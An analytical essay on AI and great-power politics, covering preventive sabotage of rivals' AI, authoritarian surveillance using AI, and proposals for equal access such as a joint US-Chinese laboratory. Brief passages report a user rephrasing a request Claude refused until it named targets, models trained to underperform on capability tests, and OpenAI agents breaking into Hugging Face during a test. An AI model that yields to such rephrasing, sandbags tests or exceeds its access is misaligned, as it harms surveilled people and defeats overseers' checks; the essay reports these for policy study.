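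The risk of escalation is harder to answer. AI data centers also serve banks, hospitals and armies, so an attack on them could do more harm than the attacker intended. Threatening to hit the attacker's own data centers may not deter it. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, observes that a state losing the race might gladly lose its own weaker AI industry if it could destroy its rival's stronger one. The leader would then have to threaten something worse. Powell shows that an advantage in striking first can also cause war, in the same way as a shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike. A hacker who has found a way into a laboratory's systems has a similar reason to act now, since the laboratory may fix the weakness tomorrow.

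Sabotage might also fail to stop the project, because a government could move its chips underground or spread its training over many sites. Large concentrations of chips are now easy to find and damage, but Mueller thinks the American industry is big and varied enough to survive more than a few small attacks.

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, Delaney puts the chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months at 60 percent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 percent. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM holds the United States back. The same figures imply about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which could start a larger war. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show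 that someone can find the motive for sabotage quite plausible and still not expect the threat of sabotage to keep the peace.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable one. They may be right about the motive, but a state can have a strong motive for sabotage and still lack an effective threat. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, so attacks on data centers are no longer unthinkable. But Iran was already fighting the United States and was not trying to prevent an American breakthrough in AI.

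Other writers would rather reduce the fear itself. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. Sharing is one form of assurance, and proposals range from exchanges between companies to a joint US-Chinese laboratory. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest giving a rival irrevocable private use of the leader's model on sealed chips. This would meet the condition in the bargaining example if the chips resisted tampering. Mueller warns that shared technology can make a rival both less suspicious and better able to attack.

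### Would the leader gain a decisive advantage?

All of these arguments are much weaker if AI cannot give one great power a decisive advantage over another. Fearon concluded in the RAND and Perry World House collection that nuclear weapons would prevent such an advantage. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost at once. This would take thousands of steps, and nobody could rehearse them all together. The defender could meanwhile add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide weapons in new places. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city.

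North Korea shows how much protection a small nuclear arsenal gives. It has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. Fearon expects this to remain true even against superintelligence, unless AI makes something like mind control possible.

Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident. They imagine sensors that reveal submarines, AI that finds every mobile launcher, and much better missile defenses. Any of these would weaken a rival's deterrent, and Fearon agrees that the response could be a costly and dangerous arms race. But to have a decisive advantage, an attacker would have to be confident that almost none of the rival's weapons would survive, and its AI might have missed a submarine or bomb.

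Nuclear weapons change the bargaining example by making war more destructive. If fighting made the laggard lose 1 instead of 0.2, a war today would be worth only 1 to it. The leader could then secure peace with concessions from today's stakes alone, however weak the laggard later became. Sabotage remains tempting because, unless it escalates, it harms the laggard far less than war.

This protection has limits. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a complete "strategic monopoly" from "subnuclear dominance," in which a state can overpower others without defeating their nuclear forces. Fearon acknowledges that a one-sided advantage in hacking could help greatly in a conventional war, at least for a time, and that better targeting could help China attack Taiwan. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so a large gap in AI could be decisive for them even if the United States and China continued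 to deter each other.

Armies also take time to adopt new technology. A design for a drone swarm still needs factories, supplies, trained crews and officers willing to change their plans. Mueller assumed in 2025 that AI able to outperform people at a broad range of important tasks would not appear before the 2030s, and that armies and governments would need more than a few years to absorb it. Progress since then makes the first assumption look too cautious, but the second concerns organizations, which change more slowly than models. RAND (2026) adds that accidents, misuse and disruption reduce a country's gains from AI, so a resilient late adopter could overtake a country that rushed ahead. Hacking is the main exception to slow adoption, since a state can use a newly discovered software flaw without building anything.

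The strongest argument that a lead in AI could become decisive is that AI could speed up its own development. Once AI systems do most of the research, a small lead could grow quickly, because the better system would also be better at designing its successor. The leader could also use its extra computing power to run more of these AI researchers. If research became four times as fast, a three-month lead would represent as much progress as a year's lead does today.

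The public evidence from 2026 does not show such a runaway lead. AI was already doing research, yet China's public models remained only months behind. Progress could still speed up, and China might not keep up because the United States has more computing power.

Delaney points out that the risk of attack depends on how fast AI improves. The most dangerous pace is a moderate one, perhaps over months or a few years, when a rival could see itself losing and still have time to act. If AI improved more slowly, rivals could copy the leader and would have less to fear. If it improved very suddenly, they might not notice in time to do anything.

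### What rivals believe

A government can start a war because it fears an advantage that its rival would never have gained. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider it far from clear that AI could give the United States a decisive advantage, but think that fear of one could still provoke an attack. They cite research on Chinese military writers, who treated the success of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, as a sign of American state power even though a private company had built it. Telling the Chinese government that American AI belongs to private companies may therefore do little to reassure it.

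Sarah Kreps, in the RAND and Perry World House collection, argues that uncertainty about rivals' progress is the main danger, and that a faster, more open race could be safer. Openness would help if the two sides were overestimating each other's strength. It could make things worse if there is a commitment problem, meaning that the leader can't credibly promise not to exploit its advantage, because the laggard might learn that its fears were justified.

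Some doubt can make peace easier. Patell and Guest observe that a rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use one to destroy other states. In the bargaining example, suppose the laggard's future chance of winning will either fall to 0.1 or stay at 0.5, and it must decide whether to fight before finding out. It fights only if it thinks the probability of the fall is above about 42 percent, so reassurance only has to keep its estimate below that point.

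Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AI will do for its armed forces. The US government has limited control over such claims, since AI companies attract investors by promising enormous changes. According to the newsletter Import AI, advisers who explain to governments how powerful AI may become could help leaders prepare, but could also convince them that they have something to fight over.

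In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war to be unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one. The bargaining problem is the same with the roles reversed, because the state with the monopoly expects to lose power as others catch up. The United States was in this position with nuclear weapons until 1949. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war before it built a bomb, but the American government let its monopoly end without fighting.

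## What does access do to people who live under repressive governments?

A deal that kept the peace between governments could still harm the people who live under them. How much harm would depend on what AI lets a ruler do that was too expensive or too risky before.

### Why rulers need willing helpers

A dictator needs soldiers who will shoot, police who will make arrests and officials who will keep the files, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, commanders of an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always stop a crackdown. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the Chinese government removed him and found other officers to lead them.

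Even willing helpers are a burden on a repressive government. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers for a population of 16 million. The state had to manage all of them, and any of them might have warned a friend.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that autocracies are limited today by how inhumane their human helpers are willing to be, and that AI would remove this limit. He worries about four tools in particular. AI could read a whole country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. Personal AI agents could shape their users' opinions over years. A few people could control huge swarms of armed drones, and a ruler could get excellent strategic advice on how to use the other three tools.

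A government that uses AI in place of analysts saves money and can watch more people, but it still needs police officers to make arrests. Only machines that use force would free it from the risk that the police or army will refuse orders, and no government yet has enough of these machines to replace them. The machines would also need technicians to maintain them, though a few hundred technicians are easier to pay well and monitor than an army.

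### Facial recognition in China and abroad

The best measurements concern facial recognition, an older kind of AI. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied its use by police in Chinese prefectures, the administrative level below the province. They matched news reports of local unrest to police purchases and to the software that AI companies registered with the government. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China’s Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*, the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts.

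Police in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases might have been rising there anyway, so economists who studied them also estimated the effect using only unrest predicted from local weather and from protests elsewhere in China. That estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

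Beraja and colleagues tested whether the technology worked by looking at unrest when the weather favored protest. Such weather increased unrest less where the police had already bought more facial recognition. One standard deviation more facial recognition software cut the weather's effect by a quarter, and buying cameras along with it cut the effect by about half. Cameras alone made no difference. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, which suggests that the police systems mattered and not just competent local government.

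Police forces also hired fewer people a year after buying the software, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is modest but direct evidence that AI can replace some of the people a ruler relies on.

Spending on repression also benefited the AI companies and helped pay for better AI. Two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company was producing 48.6 percent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. It was also three times as likely to start exporting.

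The weather is random, but police forces chose how much AI to buy, so other differences between prefectures could explain part of the result. Some estimates are also only weakly significant, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. The study supports the general mechanism, but it doesn't show how large the effect of frontier models would be, because it covers facial recognition, which identifies people at a protest, whereas a language model can read what people wrote beforehand.

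*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,636 deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, of which Chinese companies made 250 and American companies 215. Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies bought more than other countries, averaging about 18 deals each, compared with 8.5. But relative to China's other high-technology exports, its surveillance AI was about 22 percentage points more likely to go to a country if that country was an autocracy or weak democracy. American sales did not show this pattern.

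Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more from China in years of unrest, and their elections tended to become less fair in those years. In the Taipei Times (2024), the economists warned against concluding that the imports caused the decline, since a government that wants more control may pursue both. They found suggestive evidence that heavy buyers during unrest were less likely to become mature democracies later. The study counts deals, mostly without prices, so it can't show how much repression a sale made possible or whether the buyer would have found another supplier.

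### Language models in the security services

Much of the evidence on language models comes from the companies that run them, which can see what their users ask for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company stopped between January and July 2026. One was run by a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups. The unit had once needed many teams of analysts but had shrunk to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

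In Mali, a single consultant to the security authorities used Anthropic's model Claude to build a system for intercepting communications on all of the country's mobile networks. Another user, perhaps a contractor for Chinese state security, spoke no Arabic but used Claude to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude wrote messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in. The user looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, because the Chinese police could threaten those relatives.

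Governments used the same models for propaganda. Anthropic linked one user, with high confidence, to UAE officials. The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and compiled files on United Nations experts who had criticized the UAE's conduct in Sudan. The UAE's state-backed company G42 had received an American license for advanced chips in 2025.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports claimed that 300 people worked on these operations in one province. They described spreading a fake obituary of a living dissident and filing thousands of complaints to get another dissident's X account restricted, which amounts to using a foreign company's own rules for censorship. The user reported that some dissidents had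 stopped posting, but in a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, none of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views.

AI may also let governments enforce laws they would otherwise leave mostly unenforced. A Chinese law that took effect in mid-2026 forbids parents to instill ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI could realistically supply the labor to enforce a law this broad. That is a prediction, and nobody has yet measured how the government enforces the law.

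Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, analyze Anthropic's cases for Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that investigates digital spying. According to *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, they caution that the cases show only what one company could detect in a short period, and that none proves that online spying led to a physical attack. Similarly, OpenAI reports in *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) that one user wanted a proposal for a system to warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs, but that it could not tell whether anyone had built the system.

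In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Frontier models might do more than that, but Anthropic's surveillance cases can't show it because they all involved models weaker than Fable and Mythos.

### How the form of access matters

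A hosted model can refuse requests, which gives its developer a little of the influence a reluctant official has. In one Chinese case, Claude declined to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance," the official term for suppressing unrest. The user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. In Iran, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped security units build many of their tools. One was a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times app, that collected people's identities from social networks. This kind of help is hard to block because a request to fix a browser extension looks much like any other programming job.

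Anthropic banned the accounts in all of these cases, but it could not take back software that the users had already finished. Monitoring still helps expose such projects. Outsiders know about the Chinese office and the Malian consultant because both used a model that its developer could monitor.

A security service with a copy of the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. It could not retrain a sealed copy, but its officials could keep rephrasing a refused request until one version worked, with no risk of a ban.

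Civilian services carry much less risk when they reach people directly. A tutoring app is of little use to the police, especially if the developer stores its records abroad. It could become much more useful to them if the government ran it and kept every student's questions.

### Would denial weaken the ruler?

A government that loses access to a hosted model can often use another. Axios reports that Mali ended up running its surveillance platform locally with other models, and that Klein had seen other users move to open-source models. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi in mid-October 2025, but by the end of the month the same user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's reports also mentioned experiments with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen. These operations did not need the best closed models, and open-weight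 models are only months behind those.

Computing power is not much of an obstacle either, at least for text. If 20 million adults each send 50 messages a day, and each message is 30 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), they produce 30 billion tokens a day. If a small open-weight model costs ten cents per million tokens, reading every message would cost 3,000 dollars a day, or about 1.1 million dollars a year, far less than the Stasi's payroll.

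Obtaining the messages is harder because many apps encrypt them. A security service may then have to break into phones, and the strongest models could help a good deal with that. In the July 2026 tests on browser flaws, the best closed models did far better than the open-weight Kimi K3. Withholding the best hacking models might therefore protect dissidents for perhaps half a year, until open-weight models catch up, though withholding an ordinary chatbot probably would not protect them.

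Rulers may also gain less from AI than they hope. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, *Journal of Democracy*, 2026) argues that the technology has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. One plausible weakness is that frightened people hide their opinions, so a model that analyzes their posts may wrongly classify them as loyal.

A company can have a good reason to turn away a security service even if the service will find another supplier. Most people think it is wrong to help hunt down dissidents, whether or not someone else would.

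### What people lose when their country is cut off

Blocking a whole country's access to AI models may affect ordinary people more than the security services. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, yet people working for Chinese security agencies used both companies' models, some of them apparently through VPNs, which hide a user's location. A nurse or a student may not know how to use a VPN, or may be afraid to.

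Trials elsewhere give some idea of what people under repressive governments lose without access to AI, although none took place under a harsh dictatorship. In a World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, in 2024, students spent six weeks in an after-school program with a chatbot and a teacher's guidance. They scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on tests than a comparison group. Robert Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 patient visits at Kenyan clinics in 2025, in a project with OpenAI. Clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The effect on income is less clear. When Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan business owners an AI adviser, stronger businesses improved and weaker ones did worse, with no gain on average. All three trials used much weaker models than those of late 2026.

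Denying access also takes tools away from dissidents and journalists, for example those for translating leaked documents or finding spyware on a phone. US sanctions on Iran caused a similar problem by keeping ordinary software from Iranians. In September 2022, during the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini, the US Treasury widened an exemption so that companies could offer Iranians more communication tools and cloud services, while sanctions on the government stayed in place.

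Opposition groups can misuse AI as well. Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Claude impersonated a real activist in conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know about the impersonation. The group also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran.

Civilian AI may help a ruler indirectly, because better hospitals and higher incomes raise tax revenue and make a government more popular. Vaccines and grain help rulers in the same way, and few people think that justifies withholding them. The evidence supports keeping medical and educational services open to people in repressive countries while denying model weights, hacking models and custom surveillance software to those countries' security services.

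### Democracies can misuse AI too

Police in democracies buy many of the same tools. In *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026), Privacy International includes Brazil among its examples of facial recognition at protests and finds that technology is eroding human rights in both democratic and authoritarian countries.

Amodei ranks those who might misuse AI to seize or entrench power, starting with the most worrying:

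1. The Chinese Communist Party, which combines strong AI, autocratic rule and an existing surveillance state. The Chinese people are the most likely victims.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI. Their laws and customs normally keep armies and intelligence services from turning on citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around these safeguards.
3. Other non-democratic countries with large data centers. Most can't build frontier models, but they could seize the centers and use the AI that runs there.
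4. AI companies, which have the models and contact with millions of users but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

Amodei gives an American example of the second danger. The government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. Until now, nobody could have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out most citizens' loyalties. Amodei still wants democracies to have powerful AI for their defense, with a ban on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda.

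The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that Claude reaches classified US government networks through the software company Palantir, whose products American immigration officers use to track down migrants. This shows how close a developer's defense work can come to domestic policing, though it doesn't show that the officers use Claude.

The ranking is the judgment of one executive, Amodei, who gives no probabilities and whose company would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors. The ranking also depends on who has AI now. Amodei worries less about North Korea because it has no significant AI industry, so giving it frontier models would remove the main reason for its low ranking.

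A balance of power between autocracies would still leave their citizens in danger. Amodei warns that several autocracies with equally strong AI might be unable to conquer one another, but that each might become very hard for its own people to overthrow.

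## Would giving all major powers equal access keep the peace?

If leaders might go to war because they fear falling permanently behind in AI, one remedy is to make sure that no major power falls behind. With most weapons, such as submarines, a country would have to give up some of its own to do this, but a developer can share an AI model and still keep it. The leading country could therefore let its rival catch up at any time by sending it a copy of the model.

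Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) that disarmament is poorly suited to AI. When the United States and Russia cut their missile forces, they could spend the savings on something more useful, but a country that gave up frontier AI would also give up new medicines, faster science and a great deal of income.

*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), written soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model, compares the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets 50 million dollars and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run if the opponent is ten miles away, but if both are at the starting line, they should call the race off. As an illustration, suppose a government thinks being dominated would be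 four times as bad as dominating would be good. It should race only if its chance of winning is above 80 percent.

By the same logic, a country confident in its lead should keep racing. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang, puts American developers six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, with roughly seven times the computing power. An American official who thinks the months matter most might see a close race, but one who thinks computing power will decide it might believe the United States is much closer to winning and have little interest in a truce.

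### A joint US-Chinese laboratory

In the simplest form of equal distribution, each country would promise to give the other its best model. Goldstein and Salib think this would fail, because either government could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one. Testing the model it received wouldn't show the recipient whether the other country had kept a better one.

They propose a joint laboratory instead, so that both countries would have people working where the best model is made. It would merge the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. An American and a Chinese chief executive would run it together, and the two governments would share control and profits equally. Both governments would also put their AI investments into it, so that it had more computing power than any competitor and could hire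 the best researchers.

The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values. The Chinese version would presumably also accommodate censorship, which would harm Chinese citizens. Finally, the two countries would split inference compute roughly equally. Goldstein and Salib call this split perhaps the most ambitious part of the plan, and say that the same model would be of little use to a country that could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival.

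The plan works only if the joint laboratory stays ahead of every other developer. Each government would need to be confident that none of the other's models was better than the shared one, though it would not have to inspect them all. Goldstein and Salib expect the best systems to require data centers too big to hide. Even if they are right, locating a data center is much easier than determining what its chips are doing.

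American companies left out of the merger could also overtake the joint laboratory. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. On those figures, OpenAI and DeepSeek together would have less than Google. To keep the joint laboratory ahead, the US government would have to take computing power from Google and others or restrict how they use it. The government showed in June 2026 that it can force a company to withdraw a model, but controlling companies' computing power would be a far bigger intervention, and it would benefit China as well as the United States.

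### Vetoes, limits and shared access

Governments could also aim for rough equality while keeping their own laboratories. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe several "balance of power guarantees," assurances that AI will not let one major state get too far ahead of the others. Special chips could enforce some of these guarantees, but governments could also pursue them by other means.

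Under shared access, a country with a leading model would have to let the other powers use it, perhaps at a market price. They would get a sealed copy to use privately, and their access could not be revoked. Aarne and Petrie expect states to enforce this mostly through ordinary pressure, because automatic enforcement would probably need a trusted third party to hold the model until everyone had it.

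Mutual vetoes would let each bloc stop the others from going further. In the crudest version, each could switch off much of the others' computing power. A narrower veto would cover only training runs that push the frontier, or large new deployments. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use their vetoes often. The veto is meant to let a lagging state make the leader slow down or share without resorting to bombing. The lagging state could also use it to demand concessions on an unrelated issue, such as Taiwan.

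States could instead limit how far anyone may pull ahead. Caps on computing power or on the size of training runs are fairly easy to check, but better algorithms get more out of the same resources, and a state with spare computing power can find such algorithms faster. Caps on what models can do would address the danger more directly, but they need tests that a developer cannot cheat, for example by training a model to underperform on them.

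A leading state would rather keep its lead and promise only that its AI will not threaten others' security, in particular their nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie call this a sovereignty guarantee and explain why a laggard should be wary of it. A treaty can ban the threats that people foresee, such as much better missile defense, but by the time an unforeseen one appears, the laggard may be too weak to renegotiate. It should therefore press for equality while it still has leverage. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* similarly argues that both countries want humanity to survive AI, but that their interests diverge over relative gains and the distribution of power.

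The most limited proposal is to share safety techniques but not capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the United States should want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. This seems right, but because the leading state would give up very little of its advantage, sharing such techniques would do little to reassure a government that fears domination.

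### Equality between whom?

A joint laboratory would give the United States and China equal access to frontier AI but leave every other country behind. Russia, which has thousands of nuclear warheads, would then have the motive for preventive attack that the laboratory had removed for China. Countries that now get better terms by making American and Chinese suppliers compete would face two suppliers that had agreed on terms.

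Equality among all states would give Luxembourg the same systems as India. Equality among persons, which no major power is asking for, would divide computing power by population, so China would get about four times as much as the United States, and India slightly more than China. People would also need to be able to use it themselves, because a government could otherwise keep the country's share from its citizens.

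China's official position, set out in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, is that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. The reference to social system rules out making democracy a condition of those rights. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world AI cooperation organization. A laboratory shared by only two countries would be hard to reconcile with that warning.

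The United Nations has taken a similar position. In July 2024, the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on AI capacity-building that China drafted and more than 140 countries co-sponsored. Members promised to help developing countries with training and infrastructure, and called for a "non-discriminatory business environment," which China can cite against American chip controls. The resolution covers only non-military AI.

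Both proposals are about equal rights and opportunities. Neither would require a country to hand over its best model or its chips, so they fall well short of equal distribution. Chinese companies come closer to it in practice by publishing model weights, though other countries still need the computing power to run them.

### How many copies could each side run?

Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing power equals that of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate national shares of 72 percent for the United States and about 10 percent for China. If those shares hold for the whole stock, the United States has the equivalent of about 12.3 million H100s and China about 1.7 million.

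Suppose both countries have the same model, each uses half its chips to run it, and one H100-equivalent can run ten copies at once. Smuggled chips could raise the Chinese figure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The table adds these chips, assuming the customs figures missed all of them.

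| Estimate of China's chips | American copies | Chinese copies | American copies per Chinese copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without extra smuggled chips | 62 million | 9 million | About 7 |
| With the median smuggling estimate | 62 million | 12 million | About 5 |
| With the high smuggling estimate | 62 million | 17 million | Just under 4 |

The number of copies per chip is a guess, but changing it would not alter the ratios. Other estimates give different ratios. Parrack's, used earlier, was nine to one. Li (2026) reports in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave the United States 46 percent of global computing capacity and China 21 percent. That is only about two to one, but Wu seems to have counted computing in general, not just AI chips.

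The gap in computing power between the United States and China may be growing. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data, the American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. The same report puts China's share of the world's AI chips at 18 percent by number but only about 10 percent by performance, because many of its chips are weaker.

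*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) reports that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee. This figure compares only two sites, and treating it as the ratio between China and the United States would underestimate China's computing power by about half.

To equalize the two countries at once, the United States would have to give China about 5.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly three times what China has now. Giving China a larger share of new chips would be less painful. Stanford HAI finds that the world's stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and another year at that rate would add about 39 million H100-equivalents. China would draw level if it got 10.6 million more of these than the United States did. There would be enough new chips to do this, but the US government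 still restricts China's purchases of older ones.

Equal computing power also makes it easier to leave the deal, because a country can use the chips that run a shared model to train a secret one. But without equal computing power, sharing the model equally would give China the same software and perhaps a seventh of the AI workforce, which might be enough to prevent panic but would not make the powers equal.

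Even an equal split would change the balance of power that Goldstein and Salib want to preserve, because the United States now leads in AI. China also has nearly twice the manufacturing output of the United States, so if both countries had equally good drone designs, China could probably build more drones. American planners may therefore see an equal split as a loss, even if it makes a desperate Chinese attack less likely.

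### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

Political scientists have had a similar argument about nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz claimed in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that their gradual spread to more states would make war less likely. A government can start a conventional war hoping to win with few losses, but if it attacks a nuclear state, it knows it could lose several cities even if it wins. Since a few surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack, weak states can deter strong ones, and a bigger arsenal adds little.

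Waltz argued that nuclear deterrence works only if some weapons can survive a surprise attack, their owner does not have to fire them at the first warning, and commanders can prevent accidental or unauthorized launches. He thought new nuclear states would meet these conditions because they would have strong reasons to.

Scott Sagan disagreed, most fully in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995), which he wrote with Waltz. Sagan argued that the military organizations that look after nuclear weapons have their own routines, blind spots and interests. Officers are often more likely than civilians to favor preventive war. Sagan had also found that on October 26, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force test-fired a long-range missile from a California base where it had put nuclear warheads on other missiles. The test went ahead because it was on the schedule and nobody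 had canceled it.

No two nuclear states have fought an all-out war, which supports Waltz's argument. But India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Waltz stressed that the fighting stayed limited, while Sagan thought that having the bomb had encouraged Pakistan's army to try the operation.

Waltz's case depends on secure retaliation, and AI does not provide that the way nuclear weapons do. A hundred warheads can deter a state that has thousands, but nine million copies of a hacking model may not protect a country against 62 million, because attackers and defenders are competing to find the same flaws. A country can hide a spare copy of the weights on a drive, but it cannot hide the data centers it needs to run them. The United States and China would still deter each other mainly with nuclear weapons. Equal access could help keep those weapons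 safe, since each side could search its own submarines and command systems for weaknesses, using tools as good as its rival's.

Cyberattacks are also harder to trace than missile strikes. Radar and satellites can usually show where a missile came from, but hackers can route an attack through other countries. If every major power had the same model, the victim could no longer recognize the attacker by its tools either. If only two powers had the model, the victim might still guess correctly, unless someone had stolen a copy.

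Waltz also expected nuclear weapons to spread slowly and to only a few states, because bomb fuel is hard to make. A deal between two powers could keep the spread of AI similarly limited, but equal access for all states would remove that limit at once. Kreps and colleagues summarize a debate in the RAND and Perry World House collection over whether advanced AI would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power in more hands. If the greater danger is the spread of destructive power, equal access among great powers does not address it, and equal access for all states makes it worse.

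Sagan's premises apply more easily to AI. AI companies also have schedules, competing departments and accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which OpenAI had not intended. Accidents with AI could also be more varied than the nuclear accidents that worried Sagan, because AI systems, unlike bombs, can make plans of their own.

### Leaks and accidents

Each additional holder is another place from which the model's weights can leak. If every holder has a 2 percent chance of losing them in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 4 percent with two holders and about 33 percent with twenty. The real chances are unknown and surely differ by country, but a thief needs to succeed only against the least secure holder. Any holder that can retrain the model can also remove its safeguards, by accident or on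 purpose.

Supporters of equal distribution can reply that secrecy is already failing, since open-weight models trail the best public ones by only months. One commenter on *Contain and verify the endgame of US China AI competition* suggests that enough leaking and spying on both sides might produce an uneasy balance without any agreement. But a few months' warning helps a hospital or power company repair its software before criminals get the same tools. If the seals held, sharing sealed copies would preserve more of that time than handing over the weights.

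Goldstein and Salib have a better reply on accidents. Two racing countries each have a reason to do less safety work, because they could lose the lead by being cautious. A joint laboratory could spend longer on testing without either country falling behind. This argument supports a single shared project much more than it supports equal access for twenty governments that keep developing their own systems.

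### When a small lead grows

Parity may not last if even a small lead brings large rewards. Goldstein and Salib call this possibility momentum, where each step ahead is worth more than the one before. In their example, AI 5 percent better than a rival's might bring an extra 5 percent of world output, while AI 10 percent better might bring 20 percent. They argue that two equal powers would still have little reason to race, because the first steps are worth the least and the opponent can match them.

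That reply depends on the opponent seeing the steps and having time to match them. A government that expected a secret project to jump straight to a 10 percent lead would care about the 20 percent. It would also worry that its rival was making the same calculation, and might start a secret project just to be safe.

How long a cheater could stay hidden therefore matters a great deal. If AI sped up research to eight times today's pace and inspectors needed six weeks to notice a hidden project, the cheater would by then have made almost a year's progress at today's pace. The other country could also use the shared model for its own research. It might catch up if it had as many chips as the cheater, but probably not if it had only a seventh as many.

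## Should democracies get powerful AI first?

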